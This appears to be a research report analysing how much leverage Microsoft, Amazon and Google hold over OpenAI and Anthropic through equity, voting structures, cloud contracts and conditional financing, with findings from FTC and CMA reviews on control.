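The companies announced their agreement on October 28, about nine weeks before SoftBank's main deadline. Microsoft supported the recapitalization and received shares worth about $135 billion, or roughly 27% of the new company. OpenAI put the stake at 32.5% excluding its recent funding rounds. Both figures are in the lower half of the 20–49% range reported in June, so OpenAI did fairly well on the stake its executives had fought over, whether or not the negotiators were counting those rounds.

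Microsoft also did well from the recapitalization. It exchanged a capped claim for uncapped shares worth about ten times the $13 billion it had promised OpenAI since 2019. At the $852 billion valuation that OpenAI reached the following March, a 25% stake would be worth about $213 billion on paper. Blocking the recapitalization for good would have left Microsoft with its capped claim, and this must have weakened its threat to walk away.

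OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. This is Microsoft's clearest gain, although it depends on OpenAI being able to pay. In the quarter to December 2025, Microsoft's backlog of cloud orders more than doubled to $625 billion, and OpenAI accounted for 45% of it, or about $281 billion, according to Foley. Some investors saw this as bad news because OpenAI was not yet profitable. OpenAI got capacity it needed anyway, but it would owe one supplier a very large sum.

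In exchange for that commitment, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on compute, according to GeekWire. Six days later, OpenAI committed at least $38 billion to Amazon Web Services over seven years for immediate access to hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Amazon strike 7-year, $38 billion deal* (2025). A contract of that size takes longer than that to negotiate, so OpenAI and Amazon had probably prepared it while Microsoft still held the right.

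Microsoft kept Azure's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's API, which would last until a panel verified that AGI had been reached. A small exception let OpenAI serve US national security customers on any cloud. The exclusivity was commercially important because many large companies buy nearly all their computing from Amazon or Google, where they could get Claude but not OpenAI's models.

The agreement also let OpenAI develop some products jointly with other companies. Joint API products had to run on Azure, while other joint products could run anywhere. Microsoft gave up little at first by allowing this, but neither company published a definition of an "API product", and within five months they were arguing about which products counted.

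Microsoft gained the freedom to pursue AGI alone or with partners. This made it less dependent on OpenAI, and three weeks later it committed $5 billion to Anthropic. Under the new terms, OpenAI could not object to the investment. In return for its own concessions, OpenAI got smaller ones from Microsoft. It could release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, if they met certain capability criteria, and Microsoft's license no longer covered OpenAI's consumer hardware.

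### Control of the restructured company

The 27% stake did not give Microsoft control. Fortune reported that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation still controls the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, while investors and employees own most of the economic value. The joint announcement mentions no board seat for Microsoft and no right to approve future decisions. Nadella testified about a right to take part in "major decisions," so earlier contracts did contain a similar right, but the companies have not said whether it survived.

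Like Microsoft, the attorneys general of Delaware and California could have held up the restructuring. They oversee charities in their states and could have challenged it in court. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, told Fortune that the state had secured concessions on the use of charitable assets, on safety and on keeping OpenAI in California. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chair, said the company had made several changes because of its talks with the two offices. Everything Microsoft is known to have asked for concerned its shares, its cloud business or its access to technology. Judging by the public record, the attorneys general did more than Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, to shape how OpenAI would be governed.

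SoftBank paid the last $22.5 billion of its commitment on December 26, according to its *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. Together with other investors' money, that payment completed the $40 billion round.

### Amazon's $50 billion

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a much larger deal with Amazon. Amazon would invest $50 billion, and OpenAI would add $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion contract with AWS. This brought OpenAI's cloud commitment to nearly three times Amazon's investment. OpenAI also agreed to develop customized models for Amazon's consumer applications.

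The companies probably could not have signed this deal much earlier. GeekWire found in Amazon's filings that they had signed a confidentiality agreement in May 2023, four months before Amazon first invested in Anthropic. GeekWire suggests that no deal followed for almost three years partly because of Microsoft's right of first refusal and the ban on joint products. That is plausible, but the agreement shows only that the companies wanted to talk. OpenAI also needed far less compute in 2023, and Amazon may have preferred Anthropic.

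Amazon promised the first $15 billion by the end of March. The other $35 billion came with conditions:

- Amazon could invest it at any time it chose.
- It had to invest within five business days if OpenAI reached a certain milestone, which Amazon blacked out in the public version of the contract.
- It also had to invest if OpenAI notified it of a confidential filing for a stock market listing. Amazon then had until four weeks after the notice or five business days after OpenAI published its prospectus, whichever came later.
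- The obligation would lapse if none of this had happened by December 31, 2028.
- It would also lapse if the two companies' collaboration agreement ended.

The last condition gave Microsoft some leverage over a deal it was not a party to. If Microsoft could stop the collaboration in court, OpenAI might also lose the $35 billion. Outsiders could not judge how likely that was, because Amazon did not publish the collaboration agreement or how either side could end it.

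### The collision with Azure's exclusive rights

Two products in the Amazon deal came close to what OpenAI had promised Microsoft. AWS became the only outside cloud company allowed to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's business platform for running teams of AI agents. OpenAI and Amazon were also building a "Stateful Runtime Environment", which would be available through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models.

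The word "stateful" was central to the dispute. With a stateless API, a customer's program sends a prompt and gets an answer, and then the connection ends. A stateful service keeps a record of earlier work so an agent can continue a long task. In a joint statement on the day of the Amazon announcement, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that every stateless call to OpenAI's models would run on Azure, including calls resulting from the work with Amazon. The promise did not cover stateful services.

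Stateless calls and continuing services are hard to separate in practice. Suppose a retailer uses an agent to handle refunds. The agent reads a complaint, looks up the order, checks the store's policy and drafts a reply. Software on Amazon's servers can keep track of all this, but at each step it has to send text to an OpenAI model and wait for an answer. Microsoft could argue that each exchange is a stateless call and belongs on Azure. OpenAI and Amazon could argue that the retailer has bought a continuing service and never calls the API itself. Microsoft's reading would leave Amazon hosting little more than the agent's memory, while OpenAI's would limit the exclusive right to an older way of using models that customers were beginning to leave behind.

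OpenAI's announcements that day were hard to reconcile. The company told Microsoft's customers that Frontier would continue to run on Azure, and told Amazon's customers that two gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips would support demand for the stateful service, Frontier and other work. Both could be true if Frontier itself stayed on Azure while some of its agents' work ran on Trainium, but that would have raised the same question about where the models were.

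Nineteen days after the joint statement, Microsoft was considering suing Amazon and OpenAI, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Reuters in *Microsoft considers legal action over $50b Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal* (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Microsoft Weighs Legal Action as OpenAI Deepens AWS Partnership* says Microsoft thought the deal might violate the "spirit, if not the letter" of its contract. Network World's *OpenAI’s $50B AWS deal puts its Microsoft alliance to the test* (2026) says some Microsoft executives reportedly thought the technical arrangement could not work at all. Amazon and OpenAI had said they were building a system that worked around the Microsoft contract, Jackson (2026) reported in *Could Microsoft sue OpenAI over $50bn AI deal with Amazon?*. In public, Microsoft said only that it was confident OpenAI would meet its obligations.

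Microsoft never sued. It had just weakened its case by declaring in the joint statement that collaborations like Amazon's "were always contemplated under our agreements". A lawsuit that deprived OpenAI of Amazon's money would also have hurt Microsoft, which owned about a quarter of OpenAI and was waiting for it to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on Azure. The existing terms gave Microsoft a share of what OpenAI earned through other cloud companies, so it would receive some revenue from sales on AWS.

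But OpenAI could not ignore the threat either, because it was trying to win large companies as customers, and they are reluctant to build on a product that a court might withdraw.

### The April 2026 amendment

The agreement of April 27 removed the source of the dispute by allowing OpenAI to sell all its products on any cloud, whether or not they are stateful. Microsoft's license runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive.

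Microsoft got two financial terms in return. It no longer pays OpenAI a share of revenue when it resells OpenAI's products, which Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) describes as the price of ending exclusivity. OpenAI will also keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap. heise online's *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen their billion-dollar partnership* puts that percentage at 20%. The companies have not published the cap or the amount Microsoft used to pay OpenAI, so outsiders cannot tell which company the revenue-sharing changes favor.

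Microsoft also remains OpenAI's "primary cloud partner", and OpenAI's products will ship first on Azure, unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support what a product needs. OpenAI did not say how long Azure's head start will last. Three months could be a real advantage when new models appear so often, but a day would hardly matter. Read literally, the exception requires both conditions, so Microsoft might be able to delay a product that it could host but did not want to. Foley reads the exception as covering either case, which seems more likely to be what the companies meant. On that reading, OpenAI can take a product straight to another cloud if Microsoft refuses to host it.

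| Term | January 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's purchases of compute | Microsoft has a right of first refusal on new capacity | No right of first refusal; OpenAI commits to another $250 billion of Azure | Microsoft remains "primary cloud partner" |
| Sale of OpenAI's API | Azure only | Azure only until verified AGI, except for US national security customers | Any cloud, with products first on Azure |
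| Microsoft's license to models and products | Through 2030 | Through 2032, exclusive until verified AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
| Revenue sharing | In both directions | In both directions, until verified AGI | From OpenAI only, through 2030 and up to a cap |
| Microsoft's financial interest | A capped claim on profits | About 27% of the shares | Shares, with no change announced |
| Microsoft's own work on AGI | Reportedly barred until 2030 | Allowed | No change announced |

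### Whether Microsoft used, sold or lost its veto

Microsoft had the power to block OpenAI's restructuring. It withheld its consent as OpenAI's deadline approached, then agreed once it had the shares, the Azure contract and the longer license. OpenAI still got the structure it wanted. Microsoft's leverage changed what OpenAI gave up to restructure, but OpenAI would probably have made the same decision without Microsoft as an investor.

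Compute is a less clear case. Microsoft gave up exclusivity in January 2025 in return for a large Azure commitment from OpenAI, and gave up its right of first refusal in October in return for another. It may have been glad to do both. OpenAI's plans had become so large that supplying all the compute would have required one company to spend enormous sums on one unprofitable customer. David Berry, another analyst at Directions on Microsoft, similarly saw the April amendment as part of an effort by Microsoft to reduce its exposure to OpenAI. If that is right, Microsoft obtained the Azure commitments by giving up rights it no longer much wanted to use.

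Of its rights, Microsoft came closest to losing its exclusive right to sell the API. OpenAI signed with Amazon first and settled with Microsoft afterward, and Foley writes that the amendment seems to officially approve what was already happening. This slightly understates Microsoft's leverage, because its right still cast enough doubt on the Amazon products that OpenAI gave up a stream of revenue to remove that doubt. But Microsoft was selling under pressure, and it received much less than it had six months earlier, when a deadline still worked in its favor.

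The same right is also the best evidence that Microsoft used a veto, although it never had to refuse anything publicly. For years the contract prevented businesses from buying OpenAI's models through Amazon's cloud. heise online reports that OpenAI saw this as an obstacle to its corporate business. OpenAI would almost certainly have sold more widely if Microsoft had not held the right, so Microsoft's leverage was decisive in where OpenAI sold its models.

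None of the rights that changed hands concerned which models OpenAI trains, how it tests them or when it stops. Microsoft never publicly asked for a say in those matters. If it wanted one now, it would have less to bargain with, because it has already traded its consent to OpenAI's restructuring. Its remaining leverage mostly affects the cost of OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI must pay Microsoft for Azure capacity and give it a share of revenue, and the published terms give OpenAI no way to take back a model that Microsoft has already licensed.

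### Changes since April 2026

Amazon had paid its full $50 billion by the end of July. OpenAI had said on June 8 that it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*), but the filing probably wasn't the reason Amazon paid. Under the listing condition, Amazon could wait until five business days after OpenAI published its prospectus, and OpenAI does not appear to have published one by the end of July. Amazon therefore either paid early by choice or had to pay because OpenAI reached the undisclosed milestone. Either way, the money came only after the April amendment had removed Microsoft's main objection to the deal.

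OpenAI said in June that it had not decided when to go public, and no public prospectus seems to have appeared by early December. US rules generally require a company going public to attach its most important contracts, though it may black out some terms. OpenAI's prospectus would therefore probably disclose the amended agreement with Microsoft, including any approval rights Microsoft still has.

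## What Amazon and Google can and cannot do under their contracts with Anthropic

Neither Amazon nor Google can vote on Anthropic's directors or policies. Most of their leverage comes from compute, since Anthropic must pay for what it has ordered and has no published right to more. Anthropic had to describe its main agreements when it went public in November 2026, and it published its financing agreements with both investors with some terms blacked out. Its position is therefore easier to judge than OpenAI's, whose current contract with Microsoft is still secret.

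### Shares without votes

*Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists Anthropic's five classes of common stock on its cover.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on Anthropic's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly "strategic business partners", such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes, the same as Class A |
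| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

The Trust and the founders can together choose Anthropic's whole board. The trustees elect most of the directors, and the founders' company holds 50.1% of the shareholder votes that elect the rest. Google had no right to send even a non-voting observer to board meetings, according to court documents from 2025 described in Data Center Dynamics' *Google owns 14 percent of generative AI business Anthropic*.

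Class F consists of a single share, the founders' share, which has 50.1% of the votes on a general matter. If all the other voting shares have *V* votes, the founders' share has (0.501 ÷ 0.499) × *V*, or about 1.004 × *V*. When Anthropic issues more voting stock, the founders' share gains enough votes to keep its percentage.

Amazon and Google could not outvote Anthropic's founders even if their stock carried votes and every other shareholder sided with them. The founders would have 50.1% of the votes, and Class A and Class N would share the other 49.9%. Amazon and Google owned 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic after the offering, or 28% together, which would give them about 14% of the votes.

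Amazon and Google would not gain votes by selling their shares either. A Class N share generally becomes a voting Class A share when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated party, so the vote goes to the buyer. Moving the shares to a subsidiary would not convert them.

The people who could overrule the Trust all work at Anthropic or helped found it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the October document, concludes that the founders and employees can overrule the Trust if they act together, and that the Trust will run the company once enough founders have left. An employee who joins a competitor loses the Class E stock, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, a guide to the contracts Anthropic published. Google therefore could not gain that stock's votes by hiring Anthropic's staff. Dario Amodei,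 Anthropic's chief executive, also votes the shares of two charities, which cannot withdraw the proxies he holds.

The exception for legally required votes is narrow. Delaware law generally gives a class of stock its own vote on charter changes that would worsen that class's rights. Class N holders could use this vote to block an attempt to take away their share of Anthropic's value, but not to decide which models Anthropic trains or when it releases them.

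### The ownership caps and Amazon's unconverted notes

Amazon's agreement caps its stake in Anthropic at 12%, and Google's caps its stake at 14.99%. Each investor can waive its own cap, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). So the caps give Anthropic little protection against an investor that wants a larger stake, though waiving a cap would only let the investor acquire more non-voting stock.

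Amazon has already reached its cap. When Anthropic went public, Amazon still held convertible notes with $6.2 billion of principal, which could convert into 1.84 billion shares at about $3.37 each. At the offering price of $83, those shares were worth $152.8 billion. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found in the final prospectus that Amazon "elected not to waive" the cap, so only about 293 million of the shares were issued at the offering. The notes for the other 1.55 billion shares became "rollover notes". These convert at the end of each quarter if there is room under the cap, and Anthropic must repay in cash whatever has not converted by maturity.

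The contract probably calculates Amazon's stake differently from the reported 14.6%, which would otherwise breach a 12% cap. Cape Fear Advisors counts 13.2 billion shares outstanding, or about 18.1 billion including employees' options, Amazon's notes and other future shares. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares would be 12% of about 16.1 billion, so the contract probably uses a total between those two, although it might instead exclude some of Amazon's shares. Without any cap, Amazon would have owned 23.6% of the outstanding stock.

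Anthropic is unlikely to issue enough new shares for Amazon to convert the rest. If the cap works as that calculation suggests, Anthropic would have to issue roughly 13 billion more shares, about as many as it has now. Amazon can make room under the cap much faster by selling shares, and it could also waive the cap.

Amazon has a very strong reason to do one or the other before the notes mature. The unconverted notes have about $5.2 billion of principal, but the shares they could become were worth about $128 billion at the offering price, so Amazon would give up almost all of that value if it took the cash. The prospect of cash repayment therefore gives Amazon little leverage over Anthropic. Amazon may have kept the cap because a reported stake of almost a quarter would attract more attention from regulators, but that is a guess.

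Anthropic's prospectus defined its principal holders and related parties by voting securities. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) noted that this left Amazon and Google, which have no votes, out of the sections where readers would normally look for powerful shareholders. The two companies' supply and financing agreements appear elsewhere in the document.

### Money that arrives on conditions

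Amazon has promised Anthropic up to $15 billion more, available in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic meets targets for compute capacity in the two companies' commercial agreements. When Anthropic draws the money, Amazon receives shares up to the cap, and the rest remains an interest-free note. Since Amazon is already at its cap and has not waived it, the next $5 billion would probably begin at least partly as a loan.

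Anthropic blacked out the units of capacity in these targets, so it is unclear which company controls whether they are met. If a target counts capacity that Anthropic has ordered, Anthropic can largely trigger the payment on its own. If it counts capacity that Amazon has delivered, a delay at Amazon's data centers could hold up both the chips and the money. In both cases, the financing gives Anthropic a reason to expand on Amazon's cloud.

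Accounts of Google's commitment differ by $10 billion. According to Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026), $30 billion of the up to $40 billion announced in April was conditional, and Rijo also describes $30 billion that Google can tie to revenue targets. But Zinner, who read the October prospectus, found that Google had bought about $10.0 billion of non-voting preferred shares and that Anthropic could ask for up to $20 billion more through December 2030. Anthropic had drawn none of that $20 billion by the end of June.

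Google's original commitment was most likely $30 billion, of which $20 billion remained. Amazon's commitment fell from $20 billion to $15 billion when it bought $5 billion of stock in Anthropic's next funding round, Series H. If Google bought $10 billion of stock in the same round, the figures add up to the announced $40 billion, but that purchase is an inference from the totals. The $20 billion is the better figure for what Anthropic could still request when it filed.

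Google has since reduced that amount. It had an option to buy up to $10 billion of Class N stock at the public offering price, and any purchase would reduce its remaining financing commitment by the same sum, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026). Google used the option in full, so Anthropic can request at most $10 billion more. Google also gave up some leverage, because Anthropic now has money that Google might otherwise have been able to delay.

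Anthropic's access to the rest of the funding depends partly on its revenue over the previous twelve months and partly on conditions in certain compute agreements with third parties. If Anthropic misses a revenue target, Google can defer the funding tied to that target. Anthropic told investors that it had historically exceeded the targets.

A pause in training would not necessarily make Anthropic miss Google's targets. Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and about $4.6 billion in all of 2025, so its total for the twelve months to September was below $38 billion. Revenue in the third quarter alone was $17.0 billion, and three more quarters at that level would raise the twelve-month total to about $68 billion. Anthropic could therefore stop growing for some time and still report higher annual revenue. It is more likely to miss the targets if they rise steeply,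 or if customers leave because a competitor releases a better model during the pause.

At most $25 billion of Amazon and Google's combined investment remains conditional. Anthropic held $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the public offering brought in more. Losing the $25 billion would have seriously threatened Anthropic in 2024, but it would probably not change a major decision now.

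### What Anthropic must pay

Anthropic's minimum commitments are much larger than the conditional financing. Based on the figures in its November 2 filing, it must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft a total of at least $276.2 billion "regardless of actual usage".

| Supplier | Minimum | Period | Average per year | How Anthropic can end the commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion | Google seriously breaches the contract and does not fix the problem |
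| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion | Amazon seriously breaches the contract and does not fix the problem |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion | Microsoft seriously breaches the contract and does not fix the problem; Anthropic can also cancel individual blocks of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |

The yearly averages come from Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, and assume equal payments throughout each contract. Actual payments probably start lower and rise as the suppliers build more data centers.

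The Google and Amazon contracts use a "true-up", a payment that makes up a shortfall in spending. If Anthropic had to spend $11 billion with Amazon in a year and used only $8 billion of services, it would owe Amazon the other $3 billion, subject to adjustments and exceptions that Anthropic did not describe in detail. The contracts might measure the shortfall over more than a year, which would let Anthropic make up for low spending in one year by spending more later.

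A decision by Anthropic to stop training is not grounds for ending these contracts, whether the reason is a safety problem, a lack of customers or a better offer from another supplier. At the average rates, Anthropic would owe the three companies about $17 billion in minimum payments during a six-month pause, though it would still use some of the capacity it was paying for.

The commitments grew while Anthropic prepared to list its shares. The minimum commitment under the Google contract was about $114.5 billion in the October 26 filing and $121.3 billion a week later. The companies kept amending that contract through October. The minimum for Microsoft had also risen, to at least $47.2 billion, by the final prospectus.

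Google's figure also leaves out Anthropic's commitment to buy more capacity that uses TPUs, Google's own AI chips, from Google and other suppliers for delivery between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion in total, but the amount depends on prices, how much capacity the suppliers deliver and whether certain conditions for using it are met. Anthropic did not include this estimate in its table of commitments.

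Anthropic's contracts with other suppliers are easier to exit. EconoTimes reported that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments in the November 2 filing is subject to cancellation rights or depends on prerequisites for related agreements. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026), which tracks compute contracts, classes about $442 billion of Anthropic's contract value as non-cancelable. Most of OpenAI's contract value on the same tracker has no disclosed cancellation terms, so it is unclear which lab is more tightly bound.

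Anthropic can leave its agreements with SpaceXAI more easily than its ten-year contract with Amazon, but they may also give it less security. It agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. Anthropic could then leave by paying for about three more months, roughly $9 billion, but SpaceXAI could cut off Anthropic just as quickly. The Amazon contract is expensive to leave, but it gives Anthropic a claim on capacity that Amazon might otherwise sell to OpenAI or use for its own models.

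Sean reported that Microsoft told investors in October that some of the chips it rents from other companies were arriving later than planned. If the delay affects a block of capacity meant for Anthropic, Anthropic may be able to cancel that block under its contract with Microsoft. Zinner and Sean found no such right in the Amazon and Google contracts. Under those, Anthropic would apparently have to argue that a delay was a serious breach.

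### Selling Claude through three clouds

In 2025 Anthropic made about $2.16 billion of sales through Amazon's and Google's cloud marketplaces and paid the two companies about $351 million in distribution fees, or about 16 cents per dollar of sales. These figures come from *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese article by 龙 based on a Reuters report about the confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus.

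Because Anthropic sets the price and is responsible for providing the service, it counts the customer's full payment as revenue and the cloud company's fee as a marketing cost. OpenAI has told investors that this method inflates Anthropic's revenue, while Anthropic argues that the method follows accounting rules. The choice of method affects how the two labs' sales compare, but not the cloud company's share of the cash.

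Anthropic's dependence on the marketplaces may have started to fall. Sales through them made up 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, EconoTimes reported, but about 44% in the first nine months. These figures imply a share of roughly 40% in the third quarter. Marketplace sales still came to about $14.6 billion over the nine months, so a fee one percentage point higher on all of them would have cost Anthropic nearly $150 million.

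Amazon and Google also collect much of the money customers owe Anthropic. They were to collect 60% of the $909 million outstanding at the end of 2025, up from 42% a year earlier. Anthropic warned in the draft that a dispute or delay could hurt its cash flow even where it had its own contract with the customer.

Another risk factor in the draft is that the cloud companies can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, which Anthropic warned might affect how they allocate compute and how hard they promote Claude. Amazon, for example, could see which customers were paying most for Claude and offer them its own model at a lower price. Anthropic did not report that this had happened. Companies list remote dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is better evidence of what the cloud companies can do than of what they intend.

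Anthropic also presented the marketplaces as an advantage, because they let it reach customers through the clouds' large sales forces. If it lost one of them, some customers would buy directly from Anthropic or through another cloud. Others would stay with that cloud and choose a different model, especially if they had already committed to spending a certain amount there.

### What the investors could lawfully withhold

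Amazon and Google cannot simply stop providing the capacity they have sold to Anthropic. A supplier that did so because it disliked Anthropic's safety policy would presumably be in serious breach of contract, unless some undisclosed term allowed it. Anthropic could then end the agreement, which would put the rest of Amazon's $110 billion or Google's $121.3 billion at risk. But a lawsuit would not quickly replace the missing computers. Smaller delays are harder to challenge, since Anthropic might have trouble proving either that a supplier slowed construction deliberately or that the delay was serious enough.

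Both companies are much freer to refuse new business. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic already needs more compute than it has contracted for, and nothing Anthropic has disclosed obliges Amazon or Google to provide more than their existing agreements require. Either company could decline a request, give the capacity to another customer or ask for a higher price, and it could do so at any time without giving a reason. This is probably their most useful lawful threat against a lab that wants to grow quickly. It would have far less effect on a lab that had decided to pause, which would temporarily need less capacity for training.

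Amazon and Google have limited opportunities to withhold their conditional financing from Anthropic. Google can defer money only after Anthropic misses a revenue target, and Amazon's next payment depends on a capacity target. The published descriptions do not mention a right for either investor to withhold money over disagreements with Anthropic's policies. However, if Anthropic slowed its purchases of compute, Amazon could withhold its payment without raising any objection.

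When its notes mature, Amazon can also choose to recover the principal through a "set-off", by subtracting it from what Amazon owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements. That might include money that Amazon has collected from customers for Claude. If $5.2 billion of principal were still outstanding, Amazon could pay Anthropic $5.2 billion less. But the right covers only a debt that Anthropic would have to repay anyway, and does not let Amazon hold back Anthropic's sales revenue whenever they disagree.

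Anthropic's agreement with Broadcom contains a more explicit financial penalty. Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic and accepts notes for up to $42 billion of the rent. Rijo found that the notes normally carry 9% interest, but 13% if issued during a "Breach Period". The published descriptions of Amazon's and Google's financing include no comparable penalty, and Amazon's notes carry no interest.

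Under their contracts, Amazon and Google can put pressure on Anthropic only through a particular payment, delivery or sale, and Anthropic can refuse what they ask and accept the consequences. A shareholder with a majority of votes, by contrast, can replace directors for any lawful reason, including a disagreement about safety. But Amazon and Google can use their contracts without persuading other shareholders or calling a meeting. Amazon could tell Anthropic privately that it had no capacity to spare, and outsiders might never learn whether that was the real reason for refusing.

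Threatening Anthropic would also hurt Amazon. Amazon valued its Anthropic investments at $238.7 billion at the end of September, more than twice the minimum Anthropic must spend on Amazon's cloud over ten years. If a threat reduced that value by a tenth, Amazon would lose about $24 billion on paper. Amazon might still refuse Anthropic extra capacity for ordinary business reasons, such as another customer being willing to pay more.

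The disclosed terms give Amazon and Google no power to block or order a pause. They can make it more expensive for Anthropic to change its plans, mainly because it has promised to buy so much compute so far in advance. They have more power over how fast Anthropic can grow. If Anthropic wanted to train a much larger model than its existing capacity allowed, it might have to ask one of them for help, and that company could refuse.

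### What the redactions hide

Anthropic attached 33 exhibits to its October filing. They include five financing agreements with Amazon Web Services, Broadcom and Google, but Rijo's list of the exhibits includes none of the main cloud contracts with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Outsiders know about those contracts from Anthropic's summaries in the prospectus. The summaries explain how Anthropic can get out of its commitments, but not whether the suppliers have other ways out, how long they may delay a delivery, or whether a government order to stop training would excuse Anthropic from paying.

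In the agreements it did publish, Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets tied to Google's money, the capacity units tied to Amazon's, the prices of groups of chips and several prices at which notes convert into shares. US securities rules allow this for information that a company treats as private or confidential and considers immaterial, meaning too minor to affect an investor's decision. That standard protects ordinary business secrets and was not designed to show whether a supplier can influence an AI lab.

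The missing revenue targets matter most for judging Google's leverage. If Anthropic needed $40 billion in revenue over twelve months to receive the remaining money, it would pass the target at its current rate of sales. If it needed $150 billion, a few slow months could let Google defer payment. Amazon's leverage is similarly hard to judge without the missing capacity units, because they determine whether Anthropic or Amazon has more control over the next $5 billion.

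Anthropic's resale agreements are also absent from that list of exhibits. They would show how much notice a cloud company must give before it stops selling Claude, whether it can raise its fee during the contract, and whether Anthropic must offer new models on every cloud at the same time. A promise to supply every marketplace might prevent Anthropic from limiting a dangerous model to a few customers it had checked itself, unless the contract made an exception.

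## What regulators and a trial found about control

Between 2023 and 2026, officials in the United States and Britain and a federal court in California made the cloud companies and the labs hand over contracts and internal messages that outsiders would not otherwise see. British officials reached the clearest conclusion, that Microsoft could strongly influence OpenAI's business but did not control it. None of these bodies set out to learn whether an investor could change a lab's decisions about safety.

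### The American study of three partnerships

In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to produce documents and answer written questions. The commission used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The companies supplied material until September 2024, and staff in the commission's Office of Technology reported the results in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

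Staff had to protect trade secrets, so they rarely name the company or partnership that a finding concerns. "At least one partnership" could mean only the one between Microsoft and OpenAI, or all three partnerships.

The cloud companies had obtained rights to advise the labs, learn of their plans and restrict their dealings with others. At least one agreement let a cloud company's executives consult with or advise the lab, and at least one gave the company advance notice of important decisions. Staff said the companies had used such rights to different degrees.

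In at least one partnership, the lab effectively could not offer a model through its own API before launching it on its partner's cloud. If the lab had wanted to try a risky model first with a few hundred customers it could watch closely, it would have had to put the model on the partner's cloud marketplace at the same time, unless the contract made an exception that staff did not mention. The lab could still have decided not to release the model at all.

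The labs also got discounts on computing power, some of them much larger than certain advertised discounts. For comparison, Google advertised about 56% off some AI machines for customers who committed for three years. Staff did not study the private discounts that other large customers negotiate, so they could not tell how unusual the labs' prices were. But a lab that moved its work elsewhere might lose its discount on top of paying for the move.

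Switching clouds also takes time. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Azure, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving them 17 months later. Amazon's and Google's own chips were harder to leave, because labs could use them only through those companies' clouds and would have to rewrite some of their software to use another type of chip. Although leaving a supplier is expensive, the labs have still added new ones, as OpenAI did with Amazon in 2025.

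The FTC's staff found that the cloud companies learned a great deal about their partners. At least one saw its partner's weekly revenue figures, and at least one planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models. One company described employees embedded at its partner as "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge.

Two of the five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, voted to publish the study but objected to the staff's chapter on its possible implications. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) wrote that readers should skip that chapter or read it "with tremendous skepticism". He thought a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry or even about the partnerships themselves. Holyoak (2025) shared these concerns in *Concurring and Dissenting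 Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*.

Ferguson had a point about competition, since staff gathered no evidence from the labs' rivals and said that analyzing competition was beyond their scope. His objection applies to the discussion of switching costs, which comes from the disputed chapter, but not to the description of the contracts, including the consultation rights, the release restriction, the discounts and the embedded employees. Both commissioners found that description valuable.

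### The British test for influence and control

Britain's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), can review an investment even if the investor buys no majority of the votes. What matters is how much power the investor gains over the other company's policy. British law recognizes three levels:

- **Material influence** is the ability to affect the company's policy, for example by vetoing proposals.
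- **De facto control** is the ability to determine that policy in practice.
- **Legal control** comes from owning a controlling interest.

The CMA can step in when an investor gains material influence over a company's policy or moves up to a higher level of control. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) defines policy as the company's behavior in the marketplace, including its strategic direction and its ability to set and achieve commercial objectives.

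Under this test, a veto counts only as material influence. An investor could block several of a lab's plans without controlling the lab, because it could not choose the plans itself. A finding of "no control" therefore doesn't rule out the strongest grade of leverage, the power to block a decision.

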